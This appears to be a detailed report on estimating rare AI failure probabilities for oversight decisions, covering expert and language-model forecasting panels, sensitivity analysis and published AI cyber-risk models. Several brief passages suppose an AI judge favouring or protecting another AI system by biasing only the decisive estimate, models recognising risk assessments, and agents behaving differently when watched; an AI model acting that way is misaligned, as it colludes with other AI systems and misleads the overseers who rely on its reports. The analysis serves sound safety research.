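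Only the study's forecasts of when AI would reach each capability could be checked. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Nobody can check the probabilities of an epidemic in the same way. A 2028 without an epidemic would be only about 1 per cent more likely if the risk that year were 0.3 per cent than if it were 1.5 per cent. Rejecting a steady risk of 1.5 per cent a year at the 95 per cent level would take about 200 years without an epidemic.

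We can still check the answers against each other. The overall risk must be at least the probability of the virology condition times the risk if it holds. To be consistent, an expert who says 0.3 per cent overall and 1.5 per cent given the condition must believe the condition has at most a 20 per cent chance of holding, which fits the late dates the experts gave. An expert who stood by the conditional answer should have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5 per cent once o3 passed the test.

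Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed a later panel of 77 people after August 2025, using a slightly broader definition of the catastrophe. The panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 per cent, nowhere near that figure. The panels were different groups, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But it matters for an overseer who had planned to act on the conditional estimate, because after the condition was met, the new panel still gave the same number as the old unconditional estimate.

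Part of that survey could also be checked. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
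| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Share of novices who finished all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected practical help from AI too soon, whereas they had earlier expected high test scores too late. An expert on an agent's benchmark results may therefore still misjudge what it will do at work. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

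Learning the result changed the risk estimates only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Before they saw the result, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The range was only a little narrower among the 15 forecasters who were most accurate on the laboratory question. Their median was 0.18 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.

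### Why a good record says little about 1 in 1,000

Suppose an expert has an excellent record on questions with probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent, and now gives the database agent a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. To test such answers, the company could collect other events that the expert rated at 0.1 per cent and count how many happened. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 such events, none of which happened, to exclude a true rate of 1 per cent at the 95 per cent level.

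At 20 questions a day, the expert would need 15 days to answer all 300, and the company would then have to wait for the outcomes. Even if the expert were perfectly calibrated, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 events happened, and the company would then need more events. The completed test would rule out only a tenfold error.

The usual scores for forecasters hardly reflect such errors. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Higher scores are worse, and stating the wrong probability adds, on average, the square of the error. Someone who says 60 per cent when the true probability is 70 per cent adds 0.01 per question. Someone who says 1 per cent when the true probability is 0.1 per cent adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much, although that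 error could move the head from routine monitoring to full review. A forecaster can therefore rank first without having shown any skill at telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

Splitting a failure into steps that are each more likely than the failure itself makes part of the expert's judgement testable. If an expert rates 30 events at 10 per cent and no more than four of them happen, the company can reject a true rate of 30 per cent. It could, for example, run this check on estimates of how often agents receive ambiguous instructions. It would still have to trust the expert about steps that nobody has seen, and about whether one step makes the next more likely.

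### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow and hard to recruit. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked 43 cybersecurity experts to provide estimates for a model of ransomware attacks, and nine agreed. Each expert had to make as many as 50 estimates, twice. The project had nine such models to fill in, so the team used a language model to produce the estimates for the others.

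A simulated panel copies the structure of a human one. In a typical design, described by Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*, five copies of a language model receive the same evidence but different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each writes an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy summarises the answers without saying which panellist gave them, and the panellists then revise. Murray and colleagues used five roles but only one round, because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates. They also had a human expert look for implausible values.

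Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels to estimate how often a given AI agent succeeds on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the true rates were known and the panel could see how other agents did. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, produced estimates that correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other results. That accuracy is useful when success rates run from near zero to most of the tasks, but it does not show that a panel can tell whether a failure probability is above or below the head's break-even point of 0.2 per cent. The panellists were also overconfident, since their ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

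Where no true answer exists, researchers compare simulated expert panels with human ones. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues found that the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The risk model multiplies these factors, so two estimates that are each 70 per cent lower make the total risk 91 per cent lower. In some cases, the language model's estimate of how much AI increases total risk was less than a tenth of the human experts' estimate. It also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, which makes little sense if that system can do everything the weaker one can.

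Human panels are an uncertain standard. Lorenz and Fritz reran an earlier study in which two human panels had estimated the chance that someone with an AI system's help would succeed in developing malware. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. A companion report by Quarks and colleagues for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, uses simulated estimates. Jackson and colleagues accept that these estimates are coherent and point in plausible directions, but say that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Hullman and Broska (2026) find little agreement on how to show that AI stand-ins for people are valid.

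Results with older models were worse. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked several language models for prior distributions that six psychologists had already given in interviews. For correlations between psychological measurements, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of task. The researchers also asked the models for typical December weather in 25 cities, and in many cases a simple statistical model outperformed them with only two days of real data.

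Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi's *AutoElicit* (2024) had more success using a language model's priors as a starting point for predictions from small datasets, including one on urinary tract infections. Predictions made this way often had less error than those the language model gave directly. In that setting, however, each new patient's data helps correct a bad prior, while the database agent has no failures that could correct one.

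Adding panellists that run on the same model adds little independent opinion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, all copies of GPT-4o-mini. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Close agreement among 50 copies is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. A company would learn more from one panellist on each of five models from different developers.

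In 2024, language models were already approaching the accuracy of human crowds on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from that year. Halawi and colleagues had the models look up information first, and Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of several models. A language model with a good record on such questions deserves about as much trust as a human forecaster with the same record, and the same problem arises for both at probabilities around 1 in 1,000.

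### Asking AI systems to judge AI systems

Jackson and colleagues call it circular to use a language model to estimate how likely an AI agent is to fail, because the two systems are much alike. They may have learned from the same data and share the same blind spots, so the estimating model may overlook the failures the agent is prone to. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may learn to recognise risk assessments and bias their answers.

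Human experts have interests and blind spots too, as the Shuttle's managers did. Analysts therefore choose experts who have no stake in the result, and the company can likewise use models from developers other than the agent's. It can also test for favouritism by having models from two developers judge both developers' agents from the same logs. If each model rates its own developer's agents as safer than the other model does, at least one of the models is probably biased. The test cannot detect a blind spot that both developers' models share. Even a modest bias could change the decision. If a judge gave the probability of D as 0.01 instead of 0.02, the estimated failure probability would fall to 0.0015 and the head would switch to routine monitoring.

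The company might instead hide which agent the panel is judging, but Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels relied heavily on the names. When both agents and benchmarks were anonymous, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true success rates became negative on two of the three benchmarks. A panel that does not know which system it is judging may be fairer, but it may also have little evidence to use unless the company supplies detailed logs.

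Seed questions and written reasons only partly solve this problem. In the ransomware study, the reasons showed why both simulated panels had put the average ransom too low: most panellists had multiplied it by the chance that a victim pays, which the risk model already counted elsewhere. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and reran it, the gap with the human experts mostly closed. Honest mistakes of this kind are easy to find and correct. However, an AI model acting to protect another system could answer every seed question correctly, give sensible reasons and bias only the estimate that mattered.

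Jackson and colleagues would still have overseers use language models, because human experts who know both the subject and AI are so scarce. They recommend combining simulated panels with human experts and checking both against outside data. They also expect policymakers to trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if the two are equally accurate. For the database agent, it would be sensible for language models to find ambiguous questions, draft estimates and update them when the agent changes, and for people to judge the probability of D and the chance of failure given D, which together account for four-fifths of the risk.

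## When do errors in the numbers change the decision?

Experts' probabilities for rare failures may be wrong by a factor of three or ten, and nobody can check most of them. But an error harms the head of operations only if it changes her choice. If an agent with D had a 0.5 probability of failing instead of 0.10, the overall probability of failure would be 0.0105, four times the original figure, and full review would still be best. Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs could change her choice and how wrong they would have to be.

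### Changing one number at a time

The simplest analysis varies one input and keeps the others fixed. Each option's expected utility is then a straight-line function of that input, as Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*. The same is true of expected loss, so the analyst only has to find where the lines cross.

The catch probability under full review does not affect the loss from routine monitoring, which stays at 1.743. The loss from full review is 1 + 2.49 × (1 − catch probability), which reaches 1.743 at the 70 per cent found earlier. If full review catches only half of failures instead of 80 per cent, its expected loss is 2.245 and routine monitoring is the better choice. A head who kept ordering full review because she believed it caught 80 per cent would lose about half a unit more per quarter than she had to.

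The analyst can repeat this for every input.

| Input | Value used | Full review stays best between |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent has D | 0.02 | 0.015 and 0.196 |
| Probability of failure if it has D | 0.10 | 0.076 and 0.976 |
| Probability of failure if it does not | 0.0005 | 0 and 0.018 |
| Catch probability under routine monitoring | 0.3 | 0 and 0.40 |
| Catch probability under full review | 0.8 | 0.70 and 1 |
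| Cost of an uncaught failure | 1,000 | 803 and 8,032 |
| Cost of full review | 1 | 0 and 1.245 |

The probability of D could rise almost tenfold without changing the choice, but a fall of more than a quarter would change it. Experts who disagree about whether it is 0.02 or 0.1 would therefore make the same choice, while those who disagree about whether it is 0.02 or 0.01 would not.

A wrong choice loses much more in one direction than in the other, which the table does not show. If the probability of D is really 0.01, a head who orders full review loses 0.25 units compared with routine monitoring. If the probability is really 0.1, a head who orders routine monitoring loses 4.2 units compared with full review. The head should therefore worry more about estimates that are too low.

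### Why some small numbers matter so much

The straight lines become curves once the head learns something before choosing. To get the probability of failure after a flag, the analyst divides the probability of a failure and a flag together by the probability of a flag. Each of these is a straight-line function of any single table entry x, so the result is a ratio:

f(x) = (a × x + b) / (c × x + d)

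This is called a sensitivity function, and the other entries in the network determine a, b, c and d. For the safety test's false-alarm probability x, it is:

P(failure given a flag) = (0.00049 × x + 0.0014) / (0.98 × x + 0.014)

The 0.014 in the denominator is the chance that the agent has D and the test flags it. That chance is small, so even a few false alarms greatly reduce the share of alarms that are true. Once false alarms far outnumber true ones, adding more barely changes that share.

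| False-alarm probability | Probability of failure after a flag | Best choice after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | Hold back |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | Hold back |
| 0.05 | 0.0226 | Hold back |
| 0.10 | 0.0129 | Full review |
| 0.20 | 0.0071 | Full review |
| 0.50 | 0.0033 | Full review |

If the test's false alarm rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the best response to a flag changes from holding the agent back to full review. The change happens at 0.059, so an error of less than one percentage point is enough to alter the decision. To tell 0.05 from 0.059 with reasonable confidence, the company would have to test about 2,500 agents known to lack D.

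*Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) describes a distinction that Ronald Howard drew in 1968 between changing a number while keeping the same policy and changing it and solving the network again. Comparing the two results shows how much that error adds to the expected loss. With false alarms at 0.10, a head who still holds back every flagged agent has an expected loss of 1.289. Solving again gives 1.131, so the error adds 0.158 units. The test is still worth 0.367 units, compared with 0.437 before, so she would still run it, although her best response to a flag depends on the false-alarm rate, which she can hardly measure.

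Real networks behave in the same way. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, studied a network with 932 probabilities that estimates how far a patient's oesophageal cancer has advanced. One entry, set at 0.07, was the probability that an ultrasound scan shows cancer in the neck when there is none. For one patient, a small change in this entry moved the probability of stage III cancer by about half as much. If the entry had been 0.02, the probability of stage III cancer would have moved by nearly five times as much as the entry, and at 0.20 it would hardly have moved.

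A decision can be stable even when the curve is steep. For another patient, one entry had a strong effect on the probabilities, but the most likely stage stayed the same until the entry rose from 0.02 to 0.17. For a third patient, lowering an entry of 0.05 by 0.002 changed the most likely stage and might have changed the treatment. Which entries matter also depends on the test results. Before van der Gaag and Renooij entered any patient's results, only 206 of the 932 probabilities had any effect on the stage, but with results entered, as many as 826 did. An analyst should therefore repeat the analysis for each test result the head might see.

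Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit that holds in every such network. They measure changes in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If one probability of a yes-or-no event is changed, the odds of any output change by at most the same factor as the odds for that probability. The odds of failure would have to rise about 8.2-fold for holding back to become the best choice without a test. So if the head doubts only one of the three probabilities that determine the chance of failure, the odds for that probability would have to be wrong by at least that factor to make holding back best. The odds of failure would have to fall by a factor of only 1.25 for routine monitoring to become best.

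The result also explains why rounding small probabilities is dangerous. Adding 0.001 to a probability of 0.5 barely changes the odds, but adding it to a probability of 0.001 roughly doubles them.

### Experiments with noisy numbers

Some well-known experiments suggest that precise numbers matter little. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, added large random errors to the probabilities in networks that diagnose liver and bile diseases, and found only modest losses in performance. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, explain that they used three networks with 42 to 245 nodes and simulated patients whose diseases they knew. They measured performance by the average probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. At the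 lowest of three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They concluded that drawing the right diagram is much more important than getting the numbers exactly right.

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, counted correct diagnoses of real patients instead. They tested eight medical networks, the largest of which covers 11 liver diseases. Errors that typically changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.6 did little harm, but larger ones made all the networks less accurate. On the liver network, the original score rose as they added noise. The diseases were rare, and random errors in the odds raise small probabilities on average, so the true disease got a higher probability along with all the others. In the individual cases they examined, the noise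 changed which disease looked most likely.

Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argue in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* that comparisons made with this kind of noise may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. At all three of Henrion and colleagues' noise levels, most values pile up near zero and one instead, so their comparisons may not be valid.

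The reassuring part of these results may not apply to rare failures. A diagnosis combines many findings, and with enough of them the resulting probability is usually close to zero or one, where errors in individual numbers have little effect. But the head's estimate before any test combines three numbers and no findings. Henrion and colleagues warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive to such errors than networks used for diagnosis.

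The scores also give little weight to missed failures, the mistakes an overseer fears most. In Henrion and colleagues' networks, noise in the probabilities that link diseases to findings made it harder to recognise diseases that were present but had no detectable effect on ruling out diseases that were absent, so an average over both hides some of the damage. Counting correct answers has the same flaw as checking the most likely state in a filled-in table, because when failures are rare, always predicting "no failure" is nearly always right. Oniśko and Druzdzel say their measure is reasonable only when the classes are not too unbalanced.

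Henrion and colleagues argue that if noise does not degrade the diagnosis, it should not degrade the decision either. This is plausible when the best treatment follows from the most likely disease. But here the loss from an uncaught failure is 1,000 times the loss from full review, so the head's choice changes when the probability of failure passes 0.002, far below the 0.5 at which failure becomes the more likely outcome.

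Overconfident probabilities can change a decision even when they barely affect diagnostic accuracy. Oniśko and Druzdzel made some networks overconfident by lowering the smallest probability in each row and raising the largest, and this reduced accuracy less than random noise or underconfidence did. Druzdzel and Onisko had already found the same pattern in the liver network, in *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models*. In a diagnosis, the most probable disease mostly stays the same despite such errors. For the database agent, the same kind of error might lower the probability of failure from 0.00249 to 0.0005. "No failure" would still be the most likely outcome, so the accuracy score would not change, but the head would wrongly give up full review.

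### Errors that experts share

An analyst can also vary all the inputs at once. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*. A program draws a value for every input from a range of plausible values, solves the network, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is. Small probabilities are a problem because a bell curve centred close to zero produces negative values, and discarding them makes the remaining values too high on average.

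A more serious problem is that analysts usually draw each input independently. Suppose the true probability of D and the true probability of failure given D are each equally likely to be twice or half the experts' estimate. Independent errors cancel half the time. But if the same experts made both estimates after reading the same reassuring test report, the errors may always be in the same direction.

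| True values | Probability of failure | Chance if errors are independent | Chance if errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both twice the estimate | 0.0085 | 25% | 50% |
| One twice, one half | 0.0025 | 50% | 0% |
| Both half the estimate | 0.0010 | 25% | 50% |

Treating the errors as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because half of the results almost exactly equal the original estimate. It also makes the average too low, at 0.0036 instead of 0.0047, because multiplying two high values raises the average more than multiplying two low values lowers it. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that fail together.

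Errors in the estimates can compound more when a failure requires more steps. For a failure that requires five steps, each with an estimated probability equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of two, the chance that all five estimates are too low is 1 in 32 if the errors are independent and 1 in 2 if they are fully shared. When all five are too low, the true probability of failure is 32 times the estimate.

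Experts can share errors because, for example, they rely on the same benchmark, leave out the same cause, or fill in a form whose scale pushes everyone's answers upwards. Adding experts therefore helps less than it seems to. The formula for the effective number of related test prompts also applies to experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two.

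To allow for shared errors, the program can draw one multiplier in each run and apply it to every estimate that depends on the same people or evidence. Nobody has data on how strongly these experts' errors are related, so the analyst should try both independent and fully shared errors. In the two-input example, full review has the lowest expected loss either way, so the head does not need to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

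### Choosing when the experts give only a range

Experts may refuse to name a single probability, or disagree so much that an average would mean little. Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute both the scenarios and the key values in models of catastrophic AI risk. They also note that most existing work responds by describing several scenarios instead of calculating with the uncertainty.

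A credal network does calculate with it. Each row of a table contains a set of probabilities, often a range, and the output is a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the experts give these ranges for the database agent:

- The probability of D is between 0.002 and 0.1.
- The probability of failure with D is between 0.05 and 0.3.
- The probability of failure without D is between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

Lowest probability of failure = 0.002 × 0.05 + 0.998 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0003

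Highest probability of failure = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.03

The upper bound sets every estimate to its highest value at once, so it covers shared errors however strong they are. This also makes the bounds wide, and they don't show which values in between are more plausible.

Rohmer notes that an analyst who has only expert opinion has to assume a probability distribution over each range, which can make the underlying knowledge look more refined than it is. Credal networks avoid that assumption, but Rohmer adds that they need special software and that exact calculation can become infeasible in large networks. Some risk researchers also warn that such methods may confuse decision makers more than they help. Rohmer lists 20 case studies of credal networks and a related method, on subjects such as landslides and nuclear plants. In the related method, an expert can put 0.8 on "true" and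 leave the other 0.2 unassigned, meaning that the probability is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.

With a range, the head can rule out any option that does worse than some other option at every probability in the range. If the range were 0.003 to 0.015, she could rule out everything except full review. With a range of 0.0003 to 0.03, she can rule out nothing, because routine monitoring is best at the bottom of the range, full review in the middle and holding back at the top. She needs a further rule to choose among the three.

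| Choice | Expected loss at 0.0003 | Expected loss at 0.03 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | 0.21 | 21 | 16 |
| Full review | 1.06 | 7 | 2 |
| Hold back | 5 | 5 | 4.79 |

The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. Here it picks holding back, whose highest expected loss is 5 units, compared with 7 and 21 for the other two options. The rule suits a head who must defend her choice to the customers whose records are at risk, and who cannot justify any particular probability within the range. But it uses only the top of the range, so her choice would be the same if the experts had said 0.029 to 0.03, and one very pessimistic expert can determine the choice.

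It is also unclear how pessimistic the head should be. The figure of 21 units is an average over quarters with and without an uncaught failure. If she judged each option by its worst single outcome instead, the loss would be 1,000 under routine monitoring and 1,001 under full review, and she would hold the agent back even if the chance of a failure were one in a billion.

Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed in 1951 that options be compared by their regret, the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the option that would have been best. His rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is full review, whose largest regret is 2 units, compared with 4.79 and 16 for the other options. It comes out best for the same reason that it was a hedge between the three experts who disagreed. When the expected losses are straight lines, regret is never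 greatest in the middle of the range, so checking the two ends is enough.

Regret depends on both ends of the range, so holding back no longer looks free of risk when the agent is probably safe. Its weakness is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose a contractor offers to do the quarter's work by hand for 2.1 units. That offer becomes the best choice at the top of the range, which raises the largest regret from full review to 4.9. Full review then ranks behind holding back, although neither option has changed.

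### The case for one best estimate

The expected loss for a single quarter depends only on the average probability of failure, so the head can weight the parts of the range as she would weight experts who disagree. If she considers only the two ends of the range, full review is best when 0.03 gets between 6 and 66 per cent of the weight.

The calculation also shows that if she holds the agent back, she is acting as if 0.03 deserved at least 66 per cent of the weight. She may have good reasons for that, but other people can now ask what they are, whereas the worst-case rule doesn't require anyone to give such reasons.

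Errors that cancel out on average can still lead to worse decisions, which limits a related argument by Henrion and colleagues for ignoring imprecision. Suppose a disease has a probability of 0.7. A system that always gives 0.7 gets the same average score as one that gives 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, but someone who acts on each answer separately will not do equally well with both. Similarly, if the true probability of failure is 0.0025 and the network gives 0.0045 for half of the company's agents and 0.0005 for the rest, its average is correct, but the head will choose routine monitoring for half the agents and lose 0.25 units on each.

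The best estimate must also be the average of the plausible values, but experts often give the middle one. Suppose their middle value is 0.0015, and errors of about a factor of three in either direction are typical. Routine monitoring would be best at 0.0015. But if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones, which raises the average to about 0.0029. Full review is best at that average.

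A decision-maker who chooses by the average should still write down the range. An estimate of 0.006 leads to the same choice today whether it rests on a long record or a guess. But new evidence should change a guess far more, so she has more to gain from looking for evidence when her estimate is a guess.

### Buying information and keeping options open

Suppose the head thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely and nothing in between is possible. Full review is then her best choice, with an expected loss of 4.03 units. If she could find out which end is right before choosing, she would use routine monitoring in one case and hold the agent back in the other, and her expected loss would be 2.605. Finding out would therefore reduce her expected loss by 1.425 units, which is more than full review itself adds to her loss over the whole quarter. When experts disagree this much, replays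 or a better test may be a better use of time than arguing over decision rules.

The head can also use information that arrives after the agent starts work, if she has not committed to a choice for the whole quarter. Suppose that after one month tests will show which probability is correct, that she can then switch, and that costs and failures are spread evenly over the three months.

| Choice for the first month | Total loss if 0.0003 is right | Total loss if 0.03 is right | Average |
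|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | 0.21 | 10.33 | 5.27 |
| Full review | 0.49 | 5.67 | 3.08 |
| Hold back | 1.81 | 5.00 | 3.40 |

Starting with full review and then switching has an expected loss of 3.08, almost one unit less than committing to full review for the quarter. Its largest regret is 0.67 instead of 2. Holding back still has the lowest worst-case loss, but by only 0.67 units instead of 2, so the choice of decision rule matters less when switching is possible.

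The gain depends on how well the tests can separate 0.03 from 0.0003. The head would learn almost nothing from a month without failures, because such a month is only 1 per cent less likely if 0.03 is right than if 0.0003 is. If she has no test that can separate the two values, she will face the same choice a month later with the same range.

She should also consider whether she can reverse the harm a choice might cause, as well as the choice itself. She can end routine monitoring at any time, but she cannot recall customer records that have already leaked. This favours starting with the stricter option and relaxing it later. Holding the agent back is the easiest choice to undo, but an agent that does no work produces no logs or near misses to study, so in the meantime she can learn only from tests.

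## What have such models shown for frontier AI, and what do developers rely on?

Several groups have built risk models for the most capable AI systems. In 2016 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published ASI-PATH, which uses a fault tree and an influence diagram to show how a self-improving AI system might cause a catastrophe and which interventions might prevent it. ASI-PATH gave later researchers a structure to put numbers in. The models published since late 2025 contain numbers, but most of them leave out the overseer's options and the drawbacks of each.

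### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for modelling AI risk and applied it to people who use AI to attack computer systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives about 560 possibilities, so the analysts keep a small set that is realistic and likely to change with AI.
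2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who do not use AI, relying heavily on incident records.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI model of a given capability.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the total damage.

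The quantities multiply:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Modest changes therefore add up. If AI raised each of the four by half, the damage would rise fivefold.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to succeed at a given stage of the attack, assuming that a particular task is the hardest the model can solve. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers form a conditional probability table with one row for each level of capability. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst can test it and use the matching row without consulting the experts again.

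Results on test tasks are hard to relate to real attacks. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 problems in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. One of its scenarios is phishing, but neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people by email. AI models also don't always solve tasks in the assumed order of difficulty. The two surveys about a human-caused epidemic suggest that experts may also change a conditional answer once the condition comes true.

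Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches bad estimates. They altered three of the 12 probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the stated reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. For example, they had cut the chance that an attacker could collect the files needed for extortion from 90 to 25 per cent, and he replied that this step would not be much of an obstacle.

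This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had warned him that some values might be false. The published table covers only the three altered estimates, so it does not show how many of the nine genuine ones he also disputed. The changes were also large, and every value involved was between 25 and 90 per cent. A reviewer who notices such changes could still miss a change from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

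### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, expected damage was higher with the AI models available in October 2025 than without AI, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Expected damage was higher still if AI could solve every benchmark task. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

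Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and language models estimated it for the other scenarios. Some of the experts' answers were odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the estimate for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, access to AI lowered the expected damage. The language models' stated reason was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the project uses a curve with this average:

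Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI runs from 1 to 30, with 2 as the most likely value, and the estimate with AI runs from 2 to 4, with 3 as the most likely. The most likely value rises by half, but the average falls from 6.5 to 3 because the second range stops at 4 instead of 30. Murray and colleagues found that the language models often gave narrower and more even ranges than those they were shown for attackers without AI. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI makes espionage less harmful.

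One strength of the simulation is that each run takes all its numbers from a single expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are not offset by an optimist's low ones.

Other simplifications also affect the estimate of total damage. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve, which makes the estimate too high. They also leave out ways for attackers to succeed that nobody listed, and probably understate rare, very large losses, which makes it too low. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities.

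These models make one prediction that others could check. In one of the ransomware models, each criminal who both encrypts and steals victims' data would launch many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The increase should be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to see, but it would be hard to tell which AI model caused it, because AI capabilities and attack methods change at the same time.

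### A network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become intolerable. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, suggests breaking a threshold into measurable variables, such as the quality of AI-written attack code. The last node in the network could give the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and new evidence about any variable would update them.

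The paper's worked example is phishing. AI can make fraudulent messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim, automate the websites and accounts behind them, and increase their number. It can also help defenders. The example shows how an analyst could turn this description into nodes and arrows, but it does not propose a definitive threshold. According to the paper, what counts as intolerable is a question for society that statistics can't settle.

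Where data are scarce, they suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, like the imaginary failures in a beta prior. Suppose an expert thinks AI-written messages would fool 10 per cent of employees, and the analyst counts this as 20 observations. If a test then fools 10 of 20 employees, the combined estimate is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent. If the analyst had counted the expert's view as 200 observations, the estimate would be 30 out of 220, or 14 per cent.

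The weight can therefore matter as much as the estimate. Jackson and colleagues would base the weight on the expert's own confidence. This is risky because it gives the most confident experts the most influence, and most experts in the seed-question studies were poorly calibrated.

One of their proposed checks is to give the network only the data available before a known attack and see whether it predicts the attack. Researchers could run that check now on attacks from 2025. They would also need to include periods without a major attack, since a network that always predicted an attack would otherwise pass.

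### One large loss is not a failure probability

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a formula very close to the one in the database example:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure and the level of automation) × average loss when harm occurs

Under routine monitoring, the database agent's figures are 0.00249 × 0.7 × 1,000. The middle factor is the probability that overseers do not catch the failure. Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the probability that a faulty output takes effect, if every faulty output that takes effect does harm. An organisation can then estimate it by measuring how quickly staff detect and stop faults. Srivastava and Sah also include the costs of automation and oversight, so their model can recommend a level of oversight. They assume that this level does not change how often the system fails,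 which would be false for an agent that behaves differently when watched.

The formula is sound under its assumptions, but their main example misuses it. In 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and its level of automation at 0.9, and write:

$440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million

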